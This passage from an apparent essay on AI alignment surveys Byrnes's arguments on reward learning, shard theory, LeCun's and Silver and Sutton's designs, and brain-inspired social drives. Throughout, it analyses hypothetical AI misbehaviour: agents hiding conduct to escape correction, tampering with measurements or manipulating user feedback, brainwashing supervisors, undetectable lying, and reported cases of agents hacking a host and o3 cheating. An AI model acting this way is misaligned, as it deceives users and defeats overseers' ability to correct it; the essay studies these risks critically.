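Even a good goal could go wrong once its designers fixed it in place. Suppose they found the machine's concept of human flourishing and made it intensely desirable. That concept is a loose set of associations, which change as the machine learns and can conflict in new situations. Byrnes gives the example of persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to abandon his faith, which is helpful in some senses and not in others. A person facing such a question can keep consulting her feelings until she reaches a view, but the machine could do this only if its designers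 had built such feelings in.

Researchers disagree about how bad the result would be. Some foresee philosophical errors, or a future that is good but falls short of what it could have been. Byrnes leans towards expecting catastrophe, though he admits that he has no crisp argument for it. There is also a little evidence that a machine can extend a goal correctly without further reward. *CoinRun* describes a program that kept learning in the altered levels without receiving reward information there. In one situation where the standard program stayed stuck, this one went back for the coin, although a coin is much easier to define than human flourishing.

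Byrnes offers no solution to the dilemma. He suspects that human compassion partly escapes it through rewards that depend on a person's thoughts and that, only in certain situations, update what the person cares about.

### Does a learner want its reward?

Much of this argument assumes that a machine will come to pursue whatever earns it reward. Alex Turner disputed this in a 2022 essay, arguing that reward in a reinforcement learning algorithm is a number that strengthens the computations that led to it. The learner need not have any concept of reward, let alone desire it. If a machine was trying to reach a diamond when the reward arrived, training may make it more inclined to seek diamonds. It might later realise that pressing a certain button would produce an enormous reward. It might still decline, much as Byrnes refuses cigarettes, because pressing the button would not get it any diamonds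 and might change what it wanted.

Turner and others developed this idea into shard theory. A shard is a learned influence on decisions, strengthened by past rewards and activated by particular situations. A person may have one shard for the company of friends and another for sweet food. On this theory, her values are a collection of such influences, and she does not maximise any single quantity. If machines develop in a similar way, their designers need early rewards that produce some concern for people, not a flawless reward function. Once the machine could reflect on its own values, it would have a reason to protect that concern from later rewards that might corrupt it. Turner set out such a plan in 2022, using a machine that values diamonds as the test case.

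The CoinRun experiment supports Turner on the basic point. Langosco and colleagues found that the program's critic gave high values to places near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When they made the wall passable, the program ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot its critic rated highest. All the reward had come from the coin, but the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to go right.

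There are also reasons to expect some learners to pursue reward after all. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that seeking reward is a natural goal for training to produce because it is simple. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough variety makes it dominant by the end even if it is very rare at the start. Nobody trained a real system for this result, but it suggests a problem with using varied training as a remedy. In CoinRun, varied levels stop a program from settling for "go right". But if the training covers thousands of unrelated tasks, the main thing the successful actions have in common may be that they earned reward.

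Byrnes also thinks that shard theorists often have a different kind of machine in mind. Much of their discussion concerns learners that do not plan, like the CoinRun program, whereas he expects an AGI to plan and to keep learning from reward. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), he argues that planning and learning from reward are methods for achieving an objective by any available means, so an artificial superintelligence (ASI) built on them would be ruthless unless designers find a way to prevent it.

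In his more direct reply, also from 2026, Byrnes accepts that reinforcement learning does not produce perfect maximisers of reward. A ruthless person can make mistakes, hold inconsistent preferences and want many different things, but he is still ruthless because he does not care whether other people live or die. By the same reasoning, a machine that wanted paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be no safer than one that wanted only paperclips. Byrnes also considers the hope that a machine might happen to act kindly, earn reward for it and become kinder. If the reward came whenever a supervisor smiled, he would expect the machine to end up wanting smiles, because a smile is easier to recognise than kindness, comes closer in time to the reward and predicts it more reliably.

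Turner is right that a system trained on a reward need not adopt that reward as its goal, as CoinRun clearly shows. But the CoinRun program's goal was not what its designers wanted, so the example gives no reason to expect kindness. Byrnes is right that imperfect optimisation does not make a system care about people. However, his reply somewhat weakens the argument about concealment, which requires a learner that tracks reward closely enough to distinguish lies that lose it points from lies that don't. A machine with cruder values might keep a general dislike of lying, much as the CoinRun program kept moving to the right when doing so no longer earned a reward.

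If a machine's values do not closely track its rewards, Byrnes's case depends on his prediction that machines will learn to want smiles rather than to want to be kind. He gives plausible reasons but cites no experiment on a machine that plans. Shard theory explains how imperfect rewards could leave a machine with decent values, but it does not specify which rewards would do so, or in what order. Designers who accepted Turner's view would still have to work that out before the machine became able to protect the values it already had.

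## Would the designs of LeCun, or of Silver and Sutton, remain steerable?

LeCun described a design for a learning machine in 2022, and David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, proposed a different one in 2025. All three expect people to be able to control what they build. Both designs learn and plan in roughly the way that Byrnes expects of a brain-like AGI, so they are a good test of his claim that nobody knows what goals to give one.

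### LeCun's fixed costs

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a machine that tries to minimise its discomfort, or "cost", which is a negative reward. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, an actor proposes a series of actions, a world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores those states. The machine also has a memory and a "configurator" that sets up the other modules for each task.

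The cost module has two parts. Engineers write the intrinsic cost, which never learns. It contains the basic drives, such as avoiding damage or a flat battery. The critic does learn. It predicts future intrinsic costs, and it can also score progress towards a subgoal. The total cost of a state s is:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

Each ICᵢ is one fixed drive and each TCⱼ is one trained part of the critic. The configurator sets the weights u and v. The machine scores a plan by adding up C(s) over the states it predicts, and searches for the plan with the lowest total.

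Suppose a household robot has to take a tray to the kitchen while a small child is playing in the corridor. It has intrinsic costs for energy (weight 1) and expected contact with a person (weight 10), and a learned cost of 2 for each step that ends before the tray reaches the kitchen. These numbers are invented. The world model predicts that passing the child in the corridor will use 1 unit of energy, with an expected contact of 0.5, so that step costs 1 + 5 + 2 = 8. The final step into the kitchen uses 1 more unit of energy, which brings the total to 9. The route through the dining room passes nobody but uses 2 units of energy at each step, so its two steps cost 2 + 2 = 4 and 2, a total of 6. The robot chooses the dining room. It makes only the first movement before looking again and replanning, because the child may have moved.

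The hungry mouse's reward function scored only what had already happened to the mouse. LeCun's intrinsic cost also scores predicted states, so a fixed rule about contact with people can count against a plan before the robot acts. This is an advantage, but only when the robot plans its actions. LeCun also wants the machine to train quick reactions that reproduce the results of its slower planning, and these bypass both the world model and the cost module. In an unfamiliar situation, the robot could therefore do something that its cost module would have scored badly.

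### The case for guardrails

LeCun's paper is mainly about making machines more capable and gives safety only a few sentences. He writes that the intrinsic cost must not be modifiable, either by learning or from outside, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He also mentions cost terms that act as safety guardrails. *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary of the design by Meta AI, his employer at the time, gives the violation of hard-coded constraints as an example of an intrinsic cost. He also suggests social drives that would make the machine enjoy human company and praise and find human pain unpleasant. In later talks he has claimed that the approach would make AI safe and steerable.

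He has not become more worried since. In October 2026 he told reporters in Seoul that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to Park Ji-eun's Korean-language report for iNews24 (2026). He added that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear and take control. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about that summer's incidents, which included OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked, and he blamed the badly designed sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them. Better sandboxes might well have prevented the attack. But if the agents were only following instructions, the instructions allowed something nobody wanted,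 and LeCun's design depends on writing objectives that rule out such behaviour.

His design also has its own weak point, because the configurator can change how much each fixed drive counts. If it lowers the weight on contact from 10 to 1, the corridor's total cost is 3.5 plus 1, or 4.5, and the robot brushes past the child although the rule is still there. LeCun warns that complicated adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the guardrails hard to control, so he prefers simply changing the weights. In this example, though, changing one weight is enough to make a guardrail fail. The equation allows engineers to lock the weights on safety terms. They would still have to decide how the configurator learns to do the rest of its job, and LeCun calls it the "most mysterious" part of the proposal.

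### Nobody has written the code for kindness

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts much of this architecture and agrees that it might lead to a controllable, kind machine. But he objects that LeCun does not specify the contents of the intrinsic cost in enough detail to justify expecting that result.

Some of the drives LeCun lists could make a machine harder to control, for the same reason that the coffee robot is hard to control. A robot that dislikes a low battery might arrange its own supply of electricity, and a curious one might escape from people who give it nothing interesting to do. The designers could leave out the battery drive, but perhaps not curiosity. They would then have to rely on the social drives to outweigh the others, as happens in some people some of the time.

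LeCun describes the social drives in only a few phrases, such as "perceiving joy in nearby humans", so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer would build them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, including whether anyone nearby is happy, praising the robot or in pain. A network learns to predict a combined score from these ratings. The engineers then freeze the network and install it as part of the intrinsic cost.

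Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people to beds and gives them so much morphine and heroin that they thank it deliriously. The people are close by, apparently joyful, full of praise and free of pain, so the frozen network might give the scene a very high score. He concedes that the robot would not necessarily set out to do this, just as he does not seek out heroin, but he sees no strong reason to think it wouldn't. In a milder case, a robot discovers that it likes films of happy people, starts editing its own films, and finds that certain odd textures please it even more because they fool the network.

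The critic can be wrong even if the intrinsic cost is right. In the simplest training method LeCun describes, the critic learns to predict, from a remembered state, the intrinsic cost a fixed time later. Suppose that time is one minute, and a robot that plans ten seconds ahead gives a patient a drug that causes pain the next morning. Neither the plan nor the critic's prediction would include that pain. LeCun mentions more elaborate methods that add up costs over a longer future, which would help with the drug but would also require predictions about situations further from anything in the critic's memory. Byrnes's main worry is that the machine's search for low-cost plans would favour those whose cost the critic underestimates, as a strong optimiser exploits the errors of a learned judge.

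A reader objected that the intrinsic cost would receive the machine's own learned summary of a scene, not the raw video that Byrnes had assumed, and so might be harder to fool. Byrnes agreed that this could reduce one of the problems. But people would then have to label internal states that they cannot read and that change as the machine learns. Fixed instincts face the same difficulty with a learning cortex. In Byrnes's model of the brain, learned predictors connect the two, but LeCun's paper contains no equivalent for the social drives.

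Another reader suggested training separate networks to translate the internal states into text, and updating the world model slowly enough for people to keep up, perhaps with little change in any five-year period. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) grew out of these comments. H-JEPA is LeCun's proposed world model, which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next, leaving out details such as individual pixels. Slow updates would give the fixed drives a steadier target, but they would also remove much of the machine's ability to keep learning, which is a large part of the reason for building it.

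### Rewards from the user's wristwatch

In the "Reward is not enough" section of his paper, LeCun disagrees with a 2021 paper by Silver and colleagues. He argues that a machine should learn mostly by predicting what it observes, with reward playing "a relatively minor role". This claim is only about how the machine gains knowledge. LeCun says that what the machine uses the knowledge for depends on the intrinsic cost.

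Silver and Sutton give reward a much larger role. They call their proposal the Era of Experience because they think AI has taken most of what it can from human writing and will now learn more from its own actions. Their agents would have a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas a chatbot mostly handles short, separate conversations. The agents would act through more than dialogue and could plan without imitating human reasoning. Their rewards would come from the measured consequences of their actions. An expert's rating of an answer reflects what the expert already believes, so Silver and Sutton think an agent trained on such ratings cannot find ideas better than the expert's.

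One of their examples is a user who asks an agent to improve her fitness. A neural network turns this request into a reward based on her heart rate, sleep and step count. She also tells the system from time to time how satisfied she is, and the system adjusts the network accordingly. Learning therefore happens at two levels:

π(φ) = the behaviour that maximises total reward r under settings φ

φ* = the settings that maximise the user's satisfaction with π(φ)

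Suppose the reward, leaving out heart rate, is 1 point for every thousand steps and 1 point for every hour of sleep. On a normal day the user walks 8,000 steps and sleeps for seven hours, which earns 15 points. The agent finds that it can persuade her to take long walks late at night. She now walks 14,000 steps and sleeps for five hours, which earns 19 points. After a week she reports that she is exhausted, and the system raises the value of an hour's sleep to 4 points. The old routine now earns 8 + 28 = 36 points and the new one 14 + 20 = 34, so the agent stops encouraging the late walks.

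Silver and Sutton see this sort of correction as a safety benefit. They say that a system told to make paperclips could have its reward changed, in response to signs of human concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. An agent could also notice that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour. Its progress would be slowed by the time that physical experiments take. They acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

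### Who corrects whom?

Byrnes responded in 2025 that an agent could game both levels. It could interfere with the measurements, for instance by suggesting that the user fasten her watch to the dog. It could also influence her feedback, for instance by convincing her that exhaustion is a normal sign of progress. She would then report that she is satisfied, and the system would never raise the value it assigns to sleep.

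In the fitness example, the user's correction takes the agent from 19 points a day back to 15, as measured by the original settings. Over a month that is a loss of 120 points, so an agent that plans a month ahead using its current reward has a reason to keep her from complaining. An agent that has been through many corrections might come to care about her satisfaction instead, but flattery and reassurance can also raise reported satisfaction, sometimes with less effort than good advice. The agent's ability to notice that she is upset helps only if it also wants her not to be upset.

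Engineers usually fix a misbehaving agent by watching what it does, changing the training and trying again. Byrnes expects that to keep working for language models such as OpenAI's o3, whose flagrant lying and cheating he regarded in 2025 as a minor fault that companies could train away. He thinks the method will fail with agents that rely much more heavily on reinforcement learning and are capable enough to foresee the correction and hide the behaviour that would prompt it. Silver and Sutton's paperclip example assumes that people's concern will lead to a change in the reward function in time. That assumption is reasonable for a fitness adviser but much less safe for an agent that could run a company, and a longer stream of experience gives that agent more time in which it could benefit from concealment.

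The two designs have nearly opposite risks. In LeCun's, engineers set the basic goals before the machine starts, and afterwards only its weights, subgoals and knowledge can change. This would make a good intrinsic cost hard to corrupt, but it would also prevent people from correcting a bad one while the machine runs. LeCun's demand for a fixed cost is also in tension with his 2019 argument against Russell that people can revise a machine's objectives as governments revise laws. He could reconcile the two by having engineers replace the cost module between versions, provided the machine lets them. In Silver and Sutton's design, the user states the goal, a network interprets it, and both the interpretation and the agent's behaviour can change for as long as the agent runs. People can therefore correct the reward while the agent is working, but the agent can also help to corrupt it.

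Both proposals leave out the part that matters most for safety. LeCun has not specified the social drives. Silver and Sutton have not explained how the reward network would distinguish a user who is healthier from one who has been deceived, or whose feedback should count when an agent's work affects people other than its user.

### Is it too early to ask?

Missing details are normal in an early proposal. Dileep George, who founded Numenta with Hawkins and now works at Google DeepMind, has argued that safety work will make more sense once there are concrete systems to study, and that people can respond to problems as AGI gradually develops. Byrnes's criticism of LeCun gives this argument some support, because Byrnes had to invent a social drive before he could criticise it, and a reader then objected that he had connected it to the wrong inputs.

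In a 2024 reply to George, Byrnes said he wanted researchers to find out how to give a machine kind or obedient motives before they find out exactly how to build a powerful world model. He was not asking for government regulation of large training runs, which neither he nor George was enthusiastic about. His main reason, which he had already given in reply to LeCun, was that if researchers finish everything else first, they may publish a recipe for capable machines that care nothing for people, with no recipe for friendly ones that could help deal with them. Byrnes adds that the problem may take a long time and is not certain to have a solution. He compares the project to engineering a new intelligent species, and thinks all other research on such a species should wait until researchers know whether it would care about humans.

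George is probably right that some questions can only be answered with a real system, such as how well a particular critic copes with unfamiliar plans. But researchers can ask what a reward for kindness should measure before anyone finishes a world model, and Byrnes's example of a bed of heroin patients is a useful objection to one answer however an engineer wires the inputs. How much early work is worth doing depends on how much time will pass between a convincing prototype and a dangerous machine. George expects gradual development to leave enough time, but Byrnes doubts it.

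Companies are now working on both approaches. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris company that raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026) reports that AMI Labs is building world models that predict the results of possible actions and choose the best, which is the core of his 2022 design. The company's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* (2026) that it is starting with fundamental research and will not have a product within months. Silver has left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company pursuing superintelligence through reinforcement learning.

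AMI Labs promotes its approach partly on safety. IO+'s *Europe's $1B AI bet* (2026) describes the company's focus on uses where reliability, controllability and safety matter most, including factory control, robotics and health care. For many of these, engineers can write an adequate cost function today. The cost function for a chemical plant needs limits on temperature and pressure, but it doesn't need to make the controller kind. But LeCun told an audience in June 2026 that the approach might lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", and such a machine would need the social drives that his paper only sketches.

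## Could human social instincts be built into a machine?

LeCun wants a machine that enjoys human company and dislikes human pain, but he does not explain how to write either drive in code. Most people have something like both drives. Byrnes therefore proposes finding out how innate circuits in the brain produce compassion and respect for norms, and then building an edited version of those circuits into an AGI's reward function. He suggested this in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) and described a candidate circuit in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

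He does not want a faithful copy of human social instincts, because they also produce bloodlust and status-seeking. They normally operate in someone who grows up in a human body and culture, at human speed, so the same drives might have different effects in a machine.

The main difficulty is the same one the hypothalamus had with debt. Suppose Jun tells a woman that Xiu thinks she is cute. If Jun had named Fang instead, her ears and cortex would have received almost the same kind of data, but she might have felt quite differently. Her innate circuits have no information about Jun, Xiu or Fang, so something else has to trigger them at the right time.

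### An echo of another person's feeling

Suppose Maria meets her friend Tom just after he has failed an exam. Byrnes hypothesises that innate detectors in her brainstem respond to Tom's face, walk or voice and switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of another person". A thought assessor, one of the learned predictors in Byrnes's model, learns to predict this signal, so a text message from Tom can switch the signal on even when he is nowhere near.

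The detectors also turn Maria's head and attention towards Tom, which interrupts any daydream. Byrnes proposes that the signal then briefly disconnects the part of her cortex that models bodily feelings from the messages coming from her own body. That part settles on whatever feeling best fits the rest of her thoughts. Since she is thinking about Tom, the feeling is his misery as she perceives it. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It lasts a fraction of a second, and Maria does not have to notice it or deliberately imagine herself in Tom's place.

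Maria's innate circuits cannot use the cortex's concept of misery directly, but another thought assessor can translate it into a prediction of displeasure. The assessor has learned from Maria's own life that she is about to feel displeasure when her cortex represents misery. It learns only while she is paying attention to her own body. During the echo of Tom's feeling, it still produces an output but does not learn, so its prediction is not corrected by Maria herself being fine. A prediction of displeasure combined with the "another person" signal therefore indicates that someone else is suffering.

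This is different from learning what Tom means for Maria. If he were a bullying boss, a separate assessor would make her tense whenever he approached, even on days when he was cheerful and the echo reflected that.

In the last step, the innate circuits turn the other person's apparent feeling into a reward. Byrnes draws this as a diagram, which a rough formula can summarise:

reward = f × a × e

Here e is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, and f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. Maria's momentary arousal, a, reflects how much seems to be at stake. With invented numbers, Tom's misery might be −0.8, his friendship +1 and her arousal 0.5. Maria then receives a reward of −0.4, which gives her a reason to cheer him up. If Tom were an enemy, with f at −1, the same misery would give her a reward of +0.4. If he were a well-liked boss whose moods affected her career,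 a might be 1 and the reward −0.8.

Byrnes thinks several other innate circuits set the value of f. One might move people towards "friend" when Maria associates them with good things, such as food when she is hungry.

The hypothesis implies that social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. If Maria works out that Tom is looking at a saxophone, her innate circuits cannot use that fact. Byrnes says this fits everyday experience. He is very confident about the detectors and the thought assessors, and feels "pretty good" about the echo. He calls the circuit that turns the echo into compassion or spite speculative and "oversimplified at best". He does not know where the "another person" signal or the friend and enemy neurons are, but guesses they are in the middle part of the hypothalamus. The proposal was a preprint in its third version as of May 2026.

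### How one circuit could produce both sympathy and pride

Byrnes uses the term Sympathy Reward for the pleasure Maria gets from believing that a friend feels good, and for the displeasure she gets from believing that a friend feels bad. The same circuit produces Approval Reward when the friend is thinking about her. Byrnes first thought that the wish to be liked needed its own drive, but later decided that the circuit for compassion would produce it anyway.

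When someone looks Maria in the eye, they are almost certainly thinking about her, whereas someone she hears across a room may not know she exists. Eye contact also triggers the detectors strongly. The circuit therefore often fires when the other person's feelings are about Maria, and she learns to want people to feel good about her in particular. With enemies, the signs reverse, which produces what Byrnes calls Schadenfreude Reward, from seeing them suffer, and Provocation Reward, from making them angry at her.

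In Byrnes's experience, the kindest people are not always the keenest to be admired, though a shared circuit might seem to imply that they would be. He suggests that the balance between kindness and wanting admiration depends on what triggers the circuit. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but barely to a voice in the distance would mostly learn to seek approval. He thinks many autistic people have the opposite pattern, because they find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. He has not checked either idea against data.

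Sympathy Reward alone would be a poor goal for a machine. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) points out that it gives people some reason to slip a perfect antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against the friend's wishes. In people, Approval Reward discourages this, because the friend would be furious and others would disapprove. Byrnes expects a superintelligence with only Sympathy Reward to maximise bliss as ruthlessly as it would pursue any other goal (*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, 2026).

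Approval Reward can also work when nobody is watching, because in Byrnes's model a thought can trigger a real reward. He gives the example of a person who closes her eyes to avoid seeing a spider. She stays uneasy because a thought assessor has learned to trigger the innate reaction when she believes the spider is there. Similarly, imagining a friend's admiration gives her a weaker version of the pleasure of actually receiving it. Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing, and that pride is the result.

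### Alex, Hugh and approval-directed agents

*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) applies this idea to honesty. In its example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval and could probably get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. If the trick worked, the real Hugh would be impressed. But as soon as Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, which makes the plan feel bad and gives him a reason to drop it. He might still go ahead if other motives were stronger.

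The essay, from March 2026, connects this with a proposal that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed in the 2010s for an "approval-directed" agent, which would do only what its human supervisor would want it to do. The difficulty is keeping the agent from manufacturing the approval. In 2018, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, compared this with a simpler problem. A machine that tries to get the highest possible output from its scoring program will rewrite the program. It has no reason to do this if it scores each plan with its current program, which gives no credit for being rewritten. Similarly, a machine that tries to get a high rating from a person may brainwash her, but that plan scores badly if the machine judges it by what she thinks today.

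A human supervisor could not judge every plan a machine considers. Byrnes notes that one person considers millions of plans a year, and a machine's plans would be expressed in concepts the supervisor could not read. The machine would need a learned stand-in for her, which might be wrong in important cases. The stand-in would also be limited to her knowledge, so it could not judge a plan that depended on physics she had never heard of. Christiano had ideas for solving both problems, but Byrnes does not think they would work. Byrnes offers Alex as evidence that a generally intelligent brain can contain this kind of judge, but says he has no plan for building a safe machine from it.

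A reader objected that imagined approval has no connection to the facts, so if the Hugh in Alex's head approves of something harmful, nothing corrects him. The same reader doubted that good philosophers or strategists work mainly for the approval of imagined people, since most seem to want it from living colleagues. Byrnes replied that he was interested in what a brain can do, even if only a few people sometimes do it. Another reader suspected that Alex's honesty is a long-term strategy, because Hugh would turn against him if he ever discovered any dishonesty. Byrnes has answered that kind of doubt by arguing that people sometimes act on their self-image when they are confident nobody will know, or when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it.

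Readers also questioned whether Approval Reward explains norms as fully as Byrnes thinks. If Doris likes baggy jeans, Carol can win her approval by wearing them. But Carol can win it by mocking skinny jeans only if people already take mockery as a sign of what someone values, so some other motive must have started the mockery. Byrnes accepted the point and suggested that punishment begins with ordinary conflicts of interest, as when two sisters want different dinners and get angry with each other. Once everyone has learned what such anger means, a person can use it to win approval.

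### What researchers have measured

Some of the evidence comes from rats. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* cites a 2015 experiment in which rats helped another rat by choosing one arm of a T-shaped maze, and a 2014 experiment in which they freed a trapped rat, but only when they felt friendly towards it. The second result fits a reward whose effect depends on friendship. Byrnes concedes that the helper need not echo the other rat's feelings in either experiment, because it might simply find a happy squeak rewarding. He has found no evidence either way on whether rats will work to hurt a rat they dislike, rather than just threaten or attack it.

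Dulac's laboratory, studying loneliness in mice, found two groups of neurons in the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus. One group is active while a mouse is isolated and the other when it rejoins company. Mice seem to need touch to satisfy their drive for company. These findings show that an innate circuit can make an animal want a social situation much as hunger makes it want food. But a lonely mouse could satisfy this drive by huddling against a miserable one, so the drive does not amount to caring about a companion. Byrnes assigns loneliness to a separate circuit and sees little use for it in making an AGI safe.

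Nobody has located the "another person" signal, observed it disconnecting the cortex from the body, or recorded a single group of cells that produces reward in response to both a friend's pleasure and an enemy's pain. Even if researchers found all of these in mice, they would still have to show that human cells do the same and that learning turns the resulting reward into a belief such as "slavery is wrong".

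Byrnes suggests starting with the innate face detector. Researchers could find it, trace where its neurons send their output and test each destination as a candidate for the "another person" signal. He also hopes for a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which he thinks is possible within years. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Patrick Mineault and colleagues including Marblestone and Zador, proposes a broader programme for using neuroscience to make AI safer. One aim is to infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities that learning reduces. Researchers could train artificial networks on different objectives and see which networks come to resemble brain recordings. They could also use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an animal's choices to a reward that would explain them.

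An animal's choices alone would not show whether a motive is innate or learned. A rat that frees its cage-mate might have an innate reward for doing so, or might have learned that a free cage-mate is warm to sleep against. An engineer needs to know which, because only an innate reward belongs in a reward function. Combining the behavioural method with Byrnes's search for particular cells would help, since silencing an innate circuit should remove the motive and leave the animal's knowledge intact.

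### Might empathy need no special circuit?

Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, argued in 2023 that empathy is a natural consequence of learning to predict reward. A brain learns from its own injuries that pain is bad. Its representation of someone else's pain overlaps with its representation of its own, so it comes to predict that the other person's pain is bad too. On this view, any animal with a learned reward model would already have some form of empathy, and evolution only had to adjust it.

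Byrnes objects that further learning should remove the effect. Suppose that seeing a stranger in pain makes Maria's brain predict a reward of −0.8, but nothing bad happens to her, so the true reward is 0. With the learning rate of 0.2 used earlier, the prediction shrinks to −0.64 after one such encounter and about −0.09 after ten. Her brain would learn to tell the stranger's pain from her own, and she would stop caring. Byrnes's circuit avoids this by switching off learning during the echo and then issuing a real reward.

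Millidge suggested in reply that another mechanism might detect whether the person is a friend or an enemy and provide actual reward or punishment accordingly. The misplaced prediction would then be the starting point and this other mechanism would sustain it, which is close to what Byrnes proposes. They still disagree about how much evolution had to add.

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI safety, proposed a third account, the preference fulfilment hypothesis, in 2023. People constantly simulate one another to predict what others will do. Sotala suggested that they also have an innate motive to bring about what the simulated person would want, at least for those they care about. This motive responds to preferences, whereas Sympathy Reward responds to feelings. If Tom is in agony at the thirtieth kilometre of a marathon but wants to finish, Sympathy Reward pushes Maria to stop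 him, while preference fulfilment pushes her to hand him water. Byrnes would explain why she hands him water by adding Approval Reward, since Tom would resent being stopped.

The three accounts make different predictions, but nobody appears to have tested them against one another. If Millidge is right, some empathy should appear in any learner whose representations of itself and others overlap, including a machine with no social circuitry, and it should be strongest towards those most like the learner. If Byrnes is right, such empathy should fade with experience, and damage to a small group of cells below the cortex could remove a person's compassion without affecting her understanding of others. Sotala's account predicts that someone with little interest in approval would still honour a dying friend's odd request that brought nobody any pleasure. Under Byrnes's account, that person would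 have much less reason to do so.

On Millidge's account, a machine would develop some empathy without an engineer building it in, but a machine without hunger or a body that can be hurt might have little in common with people, which would limit how far that empathy extended to them. On Sotala's account, the engineer would have to find which of the machine's unlabelled concepts represent what a person wants.

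### What engineers would copy and what they would change

Byrnes would fix the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend", which removes both rewards that apply to enemies. He thinks sympathy for victims would be enough to make the machine oppose bullies, without any spite. But a machine with no capacity for spite might have trouble recognising it in people, if it reads their feelings by briefly echoing them. He says engineers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training, or find another way for the machine to recognise it. One reader expected the friendly and hostile halves to develop together in any capable system, and the system to resist having them separated.

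The machine would also need concepts of human emotions that its reward function could read. It could have similar emotions and learn to predict them, as people do in Byrnes's model. Alternatively, it could watch many videos of people, and programmers would then look inside it for the relevant concepts and label them. Byrnes leans towards the second method, although the labels could become outdated as the machine learned. Both methods would be easier with a detailed theory of human emotions, which does not exist.

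Other parts look more manageable. Ordinary software can already detect faces and speech, so engineers could build the person detectors without copying neurons. Videos could train the machine's sympathy, but it would have to talk to people who could react to it in order to want their approval. Engineers could choose whom it admires by using a classifier that recognises certain people.

### What could go wrong

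The machine might care about the wrong beings. If its detectors were too narrow, it could treat some people as most of us treat bacteria. If they were too broad, it could divert resources from people to the welfare of teddy bears. *Social drives 1* adds that sympathy can motivate people to avoid feeling it. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, so a person can feel better by helping, by looking away, or by deciding that the friend is unimportant or deserved it. A machine with the same drive could learn the same evasions. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward helps stop people from avoiding sympathy, because they like to see themselves as compassionate.

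A reader pointed out that a machine's concern for people could also fade with social distance without ever reaching zero. If it fell with the square of that distance, someone ten times as remote would count for a hundredth as much. If it fell with the fourth power, that person would count for one ten-thousandth as much. Such a machine might serve its own country's security and give almost no weight to anyone else.

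The machine's honesty might also depend on the chance of being caught. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would ever discover, so it might stop imagining being caught. Byrnes presents both sides as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist adds that people often behave badly when they have unchecked power or lose contact with others, which suggests that pride needs occasional real approval to last. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble, though he never had absolute power.

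The optimist's better argument rests on why Byrnes feels this shame. He dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, yet he is happy to disagree in public with people who will think less of him for it. He concludes that he mainly fears failing to be the honest, accurate person he takes himself to be. A machine with that motive would not wait for a chance to lie undetected. He now thinks virtues can survive extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in a certain way. The evidence for this is one person's account of his own motives, and he has never had that much power over others.

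Desires about outcomes might crowd out the virtues even if both were present at the start. Suppose a machine wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible and also wants to respect social norms. It might never break a norm but still gradually shift the norms towards letting it put everyone in permanent bliss. The optimist replies that a machine proud of respecting people would notice what it was doing and object. He also argues that an extremely strong Sympathy Reward would override everything else and an extremely weak one would have no effect, so some strength in between must let it influence the machine without dominating.

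A social instinct whose strength works in one situation may fail in another. Suppose a machine loses 100 points of pride if it deceives people, however many it deceives, and gains 1 point for each person it makes blissful. It stays honest when it can affect fifty people, but the same settings strongly favour deception when it can affect a billion. A loss of pride that grew with the number of people deceived would avoid this, but engineers would have to know how to produce it. Byrnes considers the right balance an open question, though he no longer thinks the problem is insoluble in principle.

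The machine's values might also drift. The dilemma over whether to keep reshaping a machine's desires arises here too, and Byrnes adds a version about values. Locking in "torture is bad" prevents some disasters, but a machine with locked values cannot grow morally and may apply them badly in a world nobody foresaw. Byrnes admits that he kept rejecting one approach because of one half of a dilemma, then its replacement because of the other half. He now mostly favours continued updating, since people already live that way, and would rely on the machine to look ahead and protect what it cares about. This helps only if the machine already cares about the right things when it starts looking ahead.

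### The truth-seeking nerd

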